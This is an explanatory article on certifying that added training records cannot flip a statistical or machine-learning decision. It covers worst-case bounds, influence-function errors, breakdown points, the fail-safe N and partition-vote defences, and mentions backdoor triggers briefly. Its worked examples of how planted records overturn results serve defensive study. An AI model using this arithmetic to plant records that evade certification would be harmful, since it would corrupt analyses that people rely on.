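# Certifying that added records cannot flip a decision, and the gap between certificates and attacks

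## What it means to certify a decision against added records

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of the data behind a statistical estimate or a machine-learning model to change the result. In an insertion attack, the adversary adds chosen records but leaves the existing ones unchanged. Datasets that grow by crowdsourcing, or that an analyst gathers from online repositories, are vulnerable to such attacks. A certificate is a proof that no permitted addition of up to some number of records changes the decision. The idea draws on robust statistics, which has studied since the 1960s how far stray observations can shift an estimate, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

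### The quantities involved

An estimator is any rule that turns a dataset into a number, such as an average, a regression coefficient, or the score that a classifier trained on the dataset gives to one input. The decision depends on how that number compares with a threshold. An adversary may add at most m records to the dataset, and m is called the budget. Each added record must be feasible, meaning that the adversary is assumed to be able to get it accepted. If the analyst can write out the feasible records as a finite list, that list is called a catalog. The threat model consists of these assumptions, together with what the adversary knows and may change.

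Worst-case movement, A(m), is the farthest that any feasible insertion of at most m records can move the estimate toward the threshold. Required movement, D, is the distance from the current estimate to the threshold. The critical budget, m*, is the smallest number of added records that flips the decision. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) similarly defines the robustness of a prediction as the smallest budget at which an attack on it succeeds.

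Suppose 100 exam scores between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.60, and the result is "pass" if the mean is at least 0.50. The scores sum to 60, so if an adversary who wants a fail adds k scores with sum s, the new mean is (60 + s)/(100 + k). Zeros lower the mean the most, and k of them lower it by 0.6k/(100 + k). So A(m) = 0.6m/(100 + m), and D = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Twenty zeros bring the mean to 60/120, which is exactly 0.50 and still passes. A twenty-first brings it to 60/121, about 0.496, which flips the result, so the critical budget is 21.

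A mean of exactly 0.50 passes, so flipping the decision requires a movement greater than D. If the rule required a mean above 0.50, the critical budget would be 20. The definition allows "at most m" added records because an adversary may do better by adding fewer than m. Suppose only ten zeros were available and every other feasible score was 0.9. Ten zeros would lower the mean to 0.545, but an eleventh record would raise it again, so A(m) would stay constant from m = 10 onwards.

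### From a bound to a proof

A(m) is easy to compute for a mean, but usually infeasible to compute for a trained model, because there are too many possible insertions to try and exact maximisation is often computationally hard. An analyst can certify the decision without finding the worst insertion by computing an upper bound U(m), a number that is provably no smaller than A(m). If U(m) is below D, then A(m) is also below D, and no feasible insertion within the budget flips the decision.

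For the exam, each added score z lowers the mean by (0.60 − z)/(100 + k). The current mean and z both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and k added scores can lower the mean by at most k/(100 + k). This bound holds whatever the current mean is. At k = 11 it is 11/111, or 0.099, which is below 0.10, so 11 additions cannot flip the decision. At k = 12 it is 12/112, or 0.107, which is too large to certify the decision.

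Adding 12 records cannot flip the exam result, even though U(12) exceeds D. Twelve zeros leave a mean of 0.536, a clear pass. The bound is loose because additions could lower the mean by U(m) only if the original mean were 1, and it is 0.60. When U(m) reaches or exceeds D, an insertion that flips the decision may or may not exist, and we cannot tell which from U(m) alone. U(m) also exceeds D at 21 added records, where an attack does exist.

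| Records added | Bound k/(100 + k) | Worst-case movement, scores from 0 | Worst-case movement, scores from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 0.107 | 0.064 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 21 | 0.174 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| 33 | 0.248 | 0.149 | 0.099 |
| 34 | 0.254 | 0.152 | 0.101 |

Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, attaches the same one-way condition to an audit of a treatment-effect estimate. The logic also applies to trained models. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, state the problem as a claim that training on any dataset the adversary could produce yields a model with a given property. They turn this claim into a maximisation over datasets. To bound the maximum from above, they enclose all the parameter settings that training could reach in a larger, simpler set and take the worst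 case over that set. The larger set contains settings that no permitted dataset would lead to, just as the exam bound covers an original mean of 1.

### Closing in from the other side

A successful attack is a specific feasible insertion that flips the decision, so its size is at least the critical budget. An attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous might add only scores of 0.4. A hundred of them bring the exam mean to (60 + 40)/200, exactly 0.50, so this attacker needs 101. With only the bound k/(100 + k) and this one attack, an analyst would know that the critical budget is from 12 to 101. The undecided range consists of the budgets from 12 to 100, which are neither certified nor shown to be attackable.

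A stronger attack or a tighter bound shrinks the undecided range. Adding zeros instead of 0.4s lowers the smallest known attack to 21 records and leaves budgets of 12 to 20 undecided. No score can lie more than 0.60 below a mean of 0.60, so the bound can be tightened to 0.6k/(100 + k), which certifies every budget up to 20. Budgets of 12 to 20 were therefore safe all along, but the cruder bound could not certify them. A failed search for an attack does not prove safety. For example, adding 100 or fewer scores of 0.4 never flips the decision, but adding 21 zeros does.

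A certificate depends as much on which records are feasible as on the mathematics. Suppose the examiners give every candidate at least 0.2 for attendance, so that no added score can be lower. The worst-case movement drops to 0.4m/(100 + m), and the critical budget rises to 34. The crude bound still certifies 11. A bound that uses the floor but not the current mean, 0.8k/(100 + k), certifies 14, and one that uses both certifies 33. This last certificate is three times as large as the first, but it is invalid if the floor does not hold, because 21 zeros then flip the result. Every certificate is conditional on its threat model in this way, so a certified budget has no definite meaning unless the threat model is stated with it.

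### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A method for deciding such questions is sound if it never certifies a decision that an adversary could flip, and complete if it certifies every decision that no adversary could flip. A method can trivially be sound by certifying nothing, or complete by certifying everything. The bound k/(100 + k) gives a sound but incomplete method, while the exact formula for A(m) gives one that is both sound and complete. Usage varies a little, and Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods with both properties and use "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete.

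Most practical methods give up completeness because a coarser bound takes much less computation. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* that this kind of over-approximation often yields vacuous guarantees even for robust models. Their method encodes all of training in one optimisation problem and is sound and complete, but they demonstrate it only on small models.

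Soundness can fail less obviously, usually because the proof leaves out part of the pipeline. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier labels an input by majority vote among the K training records closest to it, and standard implementations choose K by cross-validation on the same training data. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, illustrate how a planted record that is not among an input's three nearest neighbours can still change its label by shifting the chosen K from 3 to 5. A certifier that inspects only the neighbourhood and treats K as fixed misses this effect, and Li and colleagues call such an approach unsound. For any certificate, it is therefore useful to check which steps of the analysis the proof lets the added records influence.

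Combining a sound certifier with an attack search gives each decision one of three verdicts: certified, attackable or undecided. The tool that Li and colleagues built works this way, and when it finds a decision attackable, it also returns the set of training records whose removal changes the prediction. (They test robustness by removing records, a version of the problem for data that may already contain planted ones.) Their experiments show that the number of undecided cases does not indicate how many are attackable. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements with 15 test inputs, they allowed two suspect records and checked every case exhaustively: 14 predictions were robust and one was not. An earlier certifier had left all 15 undecided, so nearly all its undecided cases were safe. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, they allowed 150 suspect records. There a different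 earlier certifier left 64% of test inputs undecided, while the new tool found violations for 64% and certified the other 36%, so practically all the undecided cases were attackable.

### The influence function

Refitting an estimator for every possible insertion takes a lot of computation, so analysts often approximate a record's effect. The standard tool is the influence function, which measures how an estimate changes, to first order, when one record is given a small extra weight. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces it to work by Jaeckel and Hampel in the early 1970s.

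For an estimator that minimises a sum of losses, one per record, adding a record moves the estimate by approximately −H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the new record's loss at the current estimate and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, give the general weighted form and explain that it is popular because one inverse of H serves any number of queries and the estimated effects of several records can be added together. However, according to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of actual retraining, so the standard method misses interactions among the records of a group.

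In the exam example, the mean minimises half the sum of squared distances to the scores, so H is 100, and g for an added zero is 0.60. The approximation predicts a fall of 0.006 per zero and hence a flip at 17 zeros. The true figure is 21, because each addition also enlarges the denominator, which the approximation ignores. This error is on the cautious side, but for removals the approximation overestimates how many changes a flip takes. Suppose the 100 scores are 60 ones and 40 zeros, and someone deletes ones. The approximation predicts a fall of 0.004 per deletion and a flip at 26, but after 21 deletions the mean is already 39/79, about 0.494. An analyst who treated the approximation as a certificate would have wrongly declared 25 deletions harmless.

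Influence functions have the same defect in linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives the exact effect of deleting one observation as the first-order effect divided by 1 − h, where h is the observation's leverage, a measure of how unusual its explanatory variables are. For an observation with leverage 0.5, the influence function captures half the true effect. The paper concludes that influence functions systematically underestimate the effect of sets of observations and of highly influential single observations, and those are the cases an adversary looks for.

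When a single record is added to a linear regression, the first-order estimate never understates the size of the effect, because the exact effect is the first-order effect divided by 1 + h. With several added records, it can. Suppose a regression has two coefficients and the matrix X′X of summed products of the explanatory variables is the identity. One added record has explanatory variables (1, 1) and lies 1 above the fitted line, and another has variables (1, 0) and lies 1 below it. Their first-order effects on the first coefficient are +1 and −1, which cancel, so the predicted movement is zero, but refitting moves the coefficient by −0.2. A decision that depends on this coefficient could therefore flip even though the influence function predicts no movement.

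The influence function is still useful for ranking candidate records because it takes little compute, and an attack found with its help is real once refitting confirms the flip. An influence estimate together with a proven upper bound on its error is also a valid U(m), but it is hard to get a bound that is both proven and small. Rubinstein and Hopkins compare the influence function with a single Newton step, an approximation that takes more compute because it recomputes H for the changed dataset, and that is exact for least squares. They study logistic regression on n records with d Gaussian features, when an adversary removes the worst k records and both k and d are much smaller than √n. They find that the difference between the two approximations grows like (k² + k^½d^{3/2})/n², up to logarithmic factors. This largely explains when the influence function is adequate. But the result is a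 growth rate without explicit constants that holds with high probability under a model of the data, and a certificate requires a number for the dataset at hand. Accuracy on typical subsets is not enough either. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* cautions that an approximation may perform quite differently on the worst-case subset than on an average one.

### Insertion, deletion, replacement and label change

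An adversary might also delete records, replace them, or change only their labels (the outcomes that a classifier learns to predict). Published certificates cover different combinations of these operations, so their numbers are not comparable without conversion.

In the exam with 60 ones and 40 zeros, flipping the result takes 21 inserted zeros or 21 deleted ones. It takes only 11 replacements of ones by zeros, since each replacement removes a high score and adds a low one. If all 100 scores instead equal 0.60, insertion still takes 21 records, because its effect depends only on the sum, while replacement takes 17. Deletion never flips the result, because the remaining scores still have a mean of 0.60. A sample can thus be immune to deletion but vulnerable to insertion, and a guarantee for one does not in general carry over to the other. It may for particular estimators. For example, *Reducing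 Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proves that worst-case insertions and deletions move a median in exactly the same way.

Some guarantees imply others. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, measure an attack by the number of records that are in one dataset but not the other, so an insertion or a deletion counts as one and an altered record or label counts as two. A guarantee for a total of r therefore covers any mix of insertions and deletions that adds up to r, and it covers r/2 replacements or label changes, rounded down. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) instead counts deleting k records and inserting k others as modifying k records. Eleven replacements in the exam count as 22 on the first scale and 11 on the second. One certified budget may therefore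 look twice as large as another only because the two count changes differently.

A guarantee against replacement also covers the same number of label changes, since a label change is a replacement that keeps everything else about the record. A guarantee against label changes does not cover replacement, and neither does a guarantee against insertion. In the first version of the exam, 20 insertions cannot flip the decision but 11 replacements can, and Kim places replacement attacks outside an append-only guarantee. Inferring a guarantee against insertion from one against replacement is nearly as unsafe, because replacement leaves the number of records fixed and an estimator's output may depend on that number.

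The choice of operation also affects how much a method can certify. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) examines a classifier that takes a vote among models trained on random subsamples, and compares adversaries who may only delete, only insert or only modify training records. The share of test inputs it classifies correctly with a certificate is highest against deletion alone and lowest against modification. Allowing all three operations at once does not reduce that share any further than modification alone does.

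### A trusted sample and a suspect one

So far, we have assumed that the original 100 scores were genuine and the adversary had yet to act. Often, however, the analyst already has the sample, and some of it may be planted. The clean dataset is what would remain without the planted records, but the analyst does not know which records those are. If at most k are planted, the analyst can check every dataset left after removing up to k records. If all of them give the same decision as the full sample, the planted records cannot have changed the decision, and the analyst does not need to identify them.

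The two questions can have very different answers for the same data. With 60 ones and 40 zeros, the pass would stand even if any 20 scores were planted. With 21 planted scores it might not, since they could all be ones. With 100 scores of 0.60, the pass would stand however many were planted, as long as one genuine score is left, yet adding 21 zeros would overturn it. Finding 21 scores whose removal produces a fail shows that planted records could have changed the decision, but it is not evidence that anyone planted them.

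An analyst can combine the two guarantees to cover k past insertions and m future ones. If the decision on the observed sample survives the removal of any k records, it matches the decision on the unknown clean sample. If it also survives any feasible insertion of m records, it matches the decision on the enlarged sample.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) works through a small case of the removal question. The dataset has 13 numbers, each labelled white or black, and the learner builds a tree with a single test. The best test is whether the number is at most 10. The input 5 falls into the lower group, where seven of nine records are white, so the tree labels it white. The direct way to check whether two planted records could be responsible for that label is to train a tree on every dataset with up to two records missing, which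 means 78 + 13 + 1 = 92 trees. For 1,000 records of which up to ten may be planted, there are about 10²³ datasets to try.

Drews and colleagues avoid the enumeration by reasoning about all the datasets at once. The test at 10 remains a best one whichever two records are removed. The white share of the lower group then ranges from 5/7, if both missing records are white, to 1, if both are black. The whole interval lies above one half, so the label is white in every case. They call their method "sound but necessarily incomplete" because such intervals can include values that no actual removal produces. In one experiment, the method took 90 seconds to prove that removing up to 192 training records would not change the label of a handwritten 7, a claim that covers about 10⁴³² datasets.

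## Estimators whose tolerance can be worked out exactly

Some estimators respond to added records so simply that an analyst can find the worst insertion by hand. The largest certified budget is then one record short of the smallest successful attack, so no budget is left undecided. Most of these results come from robust statistics, which began by studying when bad records can push an estimate to any value, a more extreme event than a flipped decision.

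### The breakdown point

Davies and Gather (2005) trace the breakdown point to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971, and its simpler version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in 1983. Serfling (2009) defines the breakdown point for added records in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*. For a sample of n records, let k be the smallest number of added records that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is k/(n + k), the added records' share of the enlarged sample.

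Adding a record with value x to n others moves the mean by (x − mean)/(n + 1), which grows without limit as x does, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/(n + 1). The median withstands n − 1 added records. The sample then has 2n − 1 records, and the middle one is the nth smallest, which is still a genuine record even if every added record is enormous. One more addition puts a genuine record and an added one in the two middle places, and their average grows without limit as the added one does. The median's breakdown point is therefore exactly one half.

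An adversary can ruin the median of 100 records by replacing 50 of them or by adding 100. Either way, bad records make up half of the final sample. The two breakdown points can differ for other estimators, including some M-estimators, which minimise a sum of losses, one per record. Zhang and Li (1998), in *Breakdown properties of location M-estimators*, proved that when the loss is bounded, the replacement breakdown point converges to a smaller value than the addition one. Serfling later explained the agreement for the median by noting that replacing k of n records amounts to adding k records to the n − k that remain, and concluded that the two breakdown points always approach the same limit if both have one. His argument is sound for estimators such as the median, whose breakdown count depends only on the sample size. For other estimators, one step considers replacing a particular group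 of records when an adversary could pick a more damaging group, so Zhang and Li's result is the safer guide.

### The same arithmetic applied to a decision

Suppose 60 of 100 records lie above a threshold and 40 below, and the decision depends on whether the median is above it. After 19 low records are added, 59 of the 119 records are low, so the median, the 60th smallest, is still above the threshold. After 20 additions, the two middle records lie on either side of the threshold, and the result depends on which is closer to it. A 21st low record always flips the decision. The breakdown count of 100 therefore overstates this decision's tolerance by a factor of almost five.

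For many estimators of a typical value, the exact count follows from how strongly each record pulls on the estimate. A record x pulls the estimate θ towards itself with strength ψ(x − θ), where ψ is the derivative of the loss, and the estimate is the value at which the pulls cancel. For the mean, ψ(u) = u, so distant records pull harder. For the median, every record pulls with strength 1. For a Huber estimator, the pull grows with distance up to a cap. In all three cases the sum of the pulls falls as θ rises, so, ties aside, the estimate is at or above a threshold t exactly when the pulls at t add up to zero or more.

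Let S be the sum of the existing records' pulls at t, and let b be the strongest downward pull that any feasible record exerts there. Adding k records cannot reduce the sum below S − kb, so the decision is certified as long as kb ≤ S. If kb exceeds S, an attacker can flip the decision by adding k copies of the record with that pull. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) use the same balance of pulls to derive an exact formula for the threshold breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of the sample that someone must replace to move an estimate by a prescribed distance.

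The example is an exam with 60 scores of 0.8 and 40 of 0.3, a pass mark of 0.5, and added scores no lower than 0. In the last column, added scores can take any value.

| Estimator | Sum of pulls at 0.5 | Strongest downward pull | Zeros that flip the pass | Unlimited records for breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| Median | 20 | 1 | 21 | 100 |
| Huber, pull capped at 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 | 34 | 100 |

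The mean and the median have the same critical budget even though their breakdown behaviour is opposite. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that all M-estimators with a symmetric loss and a bounded pull that never weakens with distance have the same breakdown point. The median and the Huber estimator are both of this kind, but flipping the Huber decision takes 13 more records than flipping the median decision. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls breakdown "a very rough notion" because it ignores the distribution of the data, on which a decision depends. Similar arithmetic underlies an exact greedy method for averages of record scores and the guarantees for classifiers that count votes.

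An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be unstable under small amounts of contamination. He (1991) studied the breakdown slope, which measures the contamination needed to produce a small shift, relative to the size of the shift. All linear regression estimates based on residuals alone have a slope of zero, including some with a breakdown point of one half. A decision close to its threshold may therefore be fragile even when ruining the estimate would require contaminating half the data.

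### Tests that bad records can overturn

A significance test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be improbable were the hypothesis true. In *Test Resistance*, Ylvisaker (1977) proposed reporting two numbers beside the significance level, especially in large samples. Resistance to rejection is the smallest share of the sample that can force the test to reject, whatever the other observations are. Resistance to acceptance is the corresponding share that can force the test not to reject.

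Both are easy to compute for the sign test, which counts the observations above a hypothesised median. With 100 observations and a one-sided 5% level, the test rejects if at least 59 lie above. An adversary who controls 59 observations can always force a rejection, and one who controls 42 can always prevent it, so the resistances are 0.59 and 0.42. These figures assume that the other observations are as unhelpful to the adversary as possible. If 60 observations lie above the hypothesised median, replacing two of them with low values leaves 58, and the result is no longer significant. An adversary who can only add observations needs three low ones, because 60 out of 103 is not significant. For the same 100 records, the critical budget is therefore 3 for the test and 20 or 21 for whether the median is above the threshold.

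Zhang's *The sample breakdown points of tests* (1996) addresses this question for the sample at hand. In 1990, He, Simpson and Portnoy had already defined two measures for whole populations. Power breakdown is the fraction of contamination that can make a population with a real effect look like one without, and level breakdown is the fraction that can make a population without an effect look like one with a given effect. Suppose a share p of the population lies above the hypothesised median. Contaminating a fraction ε with low values reduces that share to (1 − ε)p, which equals one half when ε = 1 − 1/(2p). If the share starts at one half, contaminating a fraction ε with high values raises it to (1 + ε)/2, which equals p when ε = 2p − 1. For p = 0.6, power breakdown is 1/6 and level breakdown is 1/5.

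In the sample of 100, three additions are only 3% of the enlarged sample, far below 1/6. A small sample has to clear the critical value by a wide margin, so a test loses significance long before the evidence for an effect is gone. With 6,000 of 10,000 observations above the median, it takes about 1,820 low additions to remove significance, or 15% of the enlarged sample. Ke and Avella Medina prove that, under regularity conditions, the fraction similarly converges to its population value for replaced records and tests based on confidence intervals.

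A test can resist contamination that creates false findings but still be vulnerable to contamination that hides real ones. *Bounded influence and high breakdown point testing procedures in linear models* (1994) reports that the drop-in-dispersion test, a robust regression test, has a high breakdown point for level but not for power, though slight changes to its construction make both high. *Robust nonparametric inference for the median* describes a modified sign test designed to withstand a fraction ε of contamination. Its power breakdown point is (1 − ε)/2, so as ε increases, less contamination is needed to hide a real effect. The test keeps its power under the contamination it was designed for only if ε is below one third.

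*Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) describes an outlier-resistant test of whether the errors in a regression have constant variance. An adversary needs about 8% of the observations to force this test to reject regardless of the rest, while a single observation is enough for older tests such as Goldfeld–Quandt. But outliers concentrated in one part of the data distort the resistant test well before they reach 8%, so this figure does not certify a particular result either.

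Exactness is easily lost when a test divides an estimate by a standard error computed from the same data, as many do, because a bad record changes both. Ke and Avella Medina bound the two effects separately. The resulting certificate is valid but loose, because the altered dataset that is worst for one need not be worst for the other. To bound the worst case from the other side, they construct specific altered datasets. They apply the method to a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, in which 10 men took calcium and 11 took a placebo. The original data show no significant effect. With Huber estimators, altering one record can produce a significant result at the 5% level, but the upper bound proves that no single alteration can do so at the 0.1% level.

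### The fail-safe N

Researchers who combine published studies have long used the fail-safe N, a count that resembles a critical budget. It is the number of unseen studies, averaging zero effect, that would make a significant combined result non-significant. Robert Rosenthal proposed it in 1979 to address the file-drawer problem, the concern that studies without significant results stay unpublished.

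Each study contributes a Z value, which has mean 0 and variance 1 if there is no effect. The sum of k independent Z values then has variance k, so the combined statistic is the sum divided by √k. Adding N studies that average zero leaves the sum unchanged and increases the divisor to √(k + N). For a one-sided 5% test, whose critical value is 1.645, the combined result reaches the boundary when

N = (sum of Z)²/1.645² − k.

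If ten studies each have Z = 1.5, their Z values sum to 15 and their combined Z is 4.74. The formula gives 73.1, so 74 hidden studies would overturn the result. This looks reassuring, since 74 is more than seven times the number of published studies.

But an adversary has no reason to add studies that average zero. Nine studies with Z = −1 are enough to flip the decision, and so is a single study with Z = −9.6. With Z = −2, five are enough, because they lower the combined Z to (15 − 10)/√15 = 1.29. The fail-safe N is the size of one successful but weak attack, so it is an upper limit on the critical budget, not a certificate. A certificate requires a limit on how negative an added study can be. If no feasible study has a Z below −2, the critical budget is exactly five, because four studies at −2 leave the combined Z at 1.87 and studies with higher values would lower it less.

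The count can mislead even if nobody is manipulating the literature. Suppose there is no true effect and the file drawer holds the studies with Z below 1.5. Their average Z is about −0.14, since the drawer lacks the high values that would balance the low ones. Then 32 hidden studies overturn the result, fewer than half the count of 74.

### Adversaries who may add only true records

The added scores and studies considered so far could be fabricated. Now suppose the adversary can add only correct records but chooses which ones. People do this to their own data when they duplicate examples of a rare category or add rotated copies of images. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) examines when such additions can make a classifier worse.

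A one-dimensional example shows how correctly labelled additions can cause new errors. Inputs are numbers, and the true label is positive from 0.5 upwards. The data contain a negative example at 0.4 and a positive one at 0.6. One learner puts its boundary halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive, at 0.5, and makes no errors. If an adversary adds a correctly labelled negative at 0.49, the boundary moves to 0.545, and the learner mislabels inputs between 0.5 and the new boundary. A more cautious learner labels inputs as positive only from the lowest positive example upwards. It starts with errors between 0.5 and 0.6, but no correctly labelled addition can create a new one. Adding negatives has no effect, and adding a positive at 0.55 halves the region of error.

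Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if its output does not depend on the order of the records and if adding correctly labelled records never causes an error on an input it previously got right. An adversary who adds only correct records to the original sample therefore cannot raise the probability of an error on a new input, because the errors after training on the larger dataset are a subset of the errors after training on the original sample. This guarantee holds for any number of additions, and the learner does not need to identify them.

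For individual decisions this amounts to an unlimited certified budget, with two restrictions. First, it protects only correct predictions, and an analyst usually cannot tell which those are. The cautious learner's positive predictions are an exception, because they are always correct and therefore permanent, but its negative predictions may change. Second, every label must be true. One example at 0.1 falsely labelled positive would extend the positive region down to 0.1.

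The cautious learner is an instance of the Closure algorithm, which takes a class of candidate classifiers and labels an input positive only if every candidate that fits the data does so. Closure is insertion-stable for any class, because more data leaves fewer candidates and so more inputs on which they all agree. It is also accurate if the class is intersection-closed, as intervals and axis-aligned rectangles are. This means that the inputs two candidates both label positive are exactly the inputs that some candidate labels positive. The expected error is then below (21d + 34)/n with n genuine examples, whatever correct records an adversary adds, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2, so 7,600 genuine examples keep the expected error below 1%.

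A learner that ignores its data is stable, so stability alone does not make a learner good. For some classes, no learner is both stable and as accurate as the best learner on clean data. Johny uses one such class, which Mehrotra built from finite projective planes. An adversary can add correct records until the dataset would be the same under two different true rules, and the learner then has to guess between them. Every learner therefore has an expected error of at least log(en)/(30n) in some case, where e is the base of natural logarithms. This error shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/n. The class has the same VC dimension as intervals, so we cannot tell from VC dimension which classes are vulnerable.

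The penalty matters more for theory than for practice. At n = 7,600 the lower bound is about 0.004%, far below the 1% that Closure guarantees for intervals, and it would exceed Closure's bound only at extremely large n. Johny gives a sufficient condition for safety but does not show that it is necessary. For linear classifiers, which label inputs by which side of a straight boundary they fall on, it is not known whether a stable learner can match the best accuracy on clean data.

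### Whether the adversary sees the data first

An adaptive adversary sees the data before choosing what to add, while an oblivious one does not. A bound on the estimate's worst-case movement covers both because it holds for every feasible insertion into the given dataset. A guarantee against oblivious adversaries may not hold against adaptive ones.

How much an adversary gains from seeing the data depends on the estimator. In the exam, zeros are the worst addition whatever the existing scores are, so an adversary who sees the scores can work out how many zeros to add but cannot choose more damaging scores. In regression, a record's effect depends on its distance from the fitted line and on its leverage, so an adversary who knows the data can choose more harmful records.

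Correctly labelled additions do harm only when the adversary can see the data. Johny reports a result by Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty that a learner can still achieve the clean error rate of order d/n against an oblivious adversary. Mehrotra showed that, against an adaptive one, the best guarantee across all classes of VC dimension d ≥ 2 is worse by a factor of order log(en/d). The adversary needs many records to have this effect. With m additions the achievable error is at most of order d(m + 1)/n, so a fixed number of them raises the error by at most a constant factor, and Mehrotra's construction uses a budget that grows rapidly with n.

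The difference can be larger when an adversary corrupts existing records. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) cites a regression method that approaches the right answer even when an oblivious adversary has corrupted most of the responses. An adaptive adversary allowed to replace half of a sample can ruin even the median. However, the regression adversary changes only responses, so comparing the two cases does not isolate the value of seeing the data.

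Lai and Bayraktar study an adversary who sees everything and may alter every record, but only by a limited average amount. Shifting every value by η moves the mean by η, and moves the median or any other sensible estimate of location just as far. No alteration of the same average size moves the mean further. The mean is therefore as robust as possible against this adversary, although a single record altered without limit can move it arbitrarily far.

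## Guarantees from learners designed to withstand added data

Nobody can work out by hand which added records would do the most damage to a neural network, but an analyst who chooses the training procedure can limit what each added record can influence. The certificate then follows from the procedure, however the network uses its data, and needs none of the heavy computation required to certify unmodified training. Most of these designs date from 2020 to 2023.

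### A vote among models trained on separate parts

Levine and Feizi introduced Deep Partition Aggregation in 2020. It uses a hash function (a fixed rule that turns each record into a whole number) to assign every record to one of k parts. The analyst trains one model on each part. To classify an input, all k models vote and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the labels settles ties.

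An added record falls into one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. At worst it moves a vote from the leading label to the strongest rival, which cuts the lead by two. If the leader has a votes and the rival has b, then after m added records the leader has at least a − m votes and the rival at most b + m. The decision stands as long as 2m is less than a − b, or equal to it when ties favour the leader. With 50 parts and a vote of 34 to 10, 11 added records leave the leader with at least 23 votes and the rival with at most 21. A twelfth can produce a tie at 22, so the certificate covers 12 added records if ties favour the leader and 11 otherwise. The number of records covered can never exceed half the number of parts.

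The proof requires that a record's part depend only on the record itself. If the analyst assigned records to parts in turn, inserting one near the start would move all the later ones to different parts and could change every vote. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records within each part and fix the random seed. They hash an image by summing its pixel values, and the remainder after division by k determines its part. An adversary could put a record in a chosen part by adjusting a few pixels, but the bound still holds.

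The certificate also covers many backdoor attacks, in which the adversary plants training records and later adds a trigger pattern to the input. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the certificate applies only if the trigger does not work on a model trained without the planted records.

With more parts, each model has less influence on the vote, but it also has fewer records to learn from. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's vote was correct for 70.16% of test images with 50 parts, 55.65% with 250 and 44.52% with 1,000. With 50 parts, half the test images were both classified correctly and certified against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 parts, that number fell to five, and with 1,000, fewer than half the images were classified correctly, even before any changes to the data. MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, is much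 easier. With 3,000 parts, the individual models were right only 49.54% of the time, but the vote was right 93.36% of the time, and half the test images were certified against 509 changes.

The bound is loose because it assumes that one added record can change a part's vote. Suppose 100 exam scores all equal 0.60, and the examiners hash candidate numbers into ten parts of ten. Each part votes "pass" if its mean is at least 0.50, and a tied vote is a pass. The vote is 10 to 0, which certifies five additions. But a part with two added zeros still has a mean of 0.50, so an adversary needs three zeros to change one vote and 18 to change the six votes required for a fail. The critical budget is therefore 18, more than three times the certified budget. For a neural network trained on 1,000 images, nobody knows how many added records it takes to change a vote, so the certificate has to assume that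 one is enough.

### Overlapping parts and a second round

Finite aggregation removes some of this slack by letting each record contribute to several models. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) split the data into kd small buckets and sent each bucket to d of kd models, so each model still trains on about 1/k of the data and each record still reaches 1/k of the models.

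With k = 50 and d = 32, an added record can affect 32 of 1,600 models. The lead falls by the full 64 votes only if all 32 were voting for the leader and switch to the rival. A model already voting for the rival cannot reduce the lead further, and one voting for a third label can reduce it by only one vote. The analyst calculates the largest possible loss for each bucket and adds up the m largest. This never gives a smaller certified budget than the plain bound on the same votes. On CIFAR-10 it gave a larger one for 37.92% of test images, by 1.18 records on average. Accuracy on clean data was unchanged, but the method required training 32 times as many models.

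*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes that go to neither of the top two labels. The first round picks the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose the first-round vote is 34 to 10, with six models backing a third label, and ties favour the leader. If those six prefer the leader to the runner-up, the second round is 40 to 10. An adversary now has to change the votes of 16 models to flip the result, so the certified budget rises from 12 to 15.

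The certificate must also cover an adversary who pushes two labels above the leader in the first round, which would take 18 models here, or who helps the third label into the run-off. Suppose the ten models that back the runner-up prefer the third label to the leader. If the adversary turns ten of the leader's models to the third label, the first round gives the leader 24 votes, the third label 16 and the runner-up 10, and the third label then wins the run-off by 26 to 24. The certified budget for this input is nine, less than under the plain vote, so the run-off is an improvement on average but not for every input.

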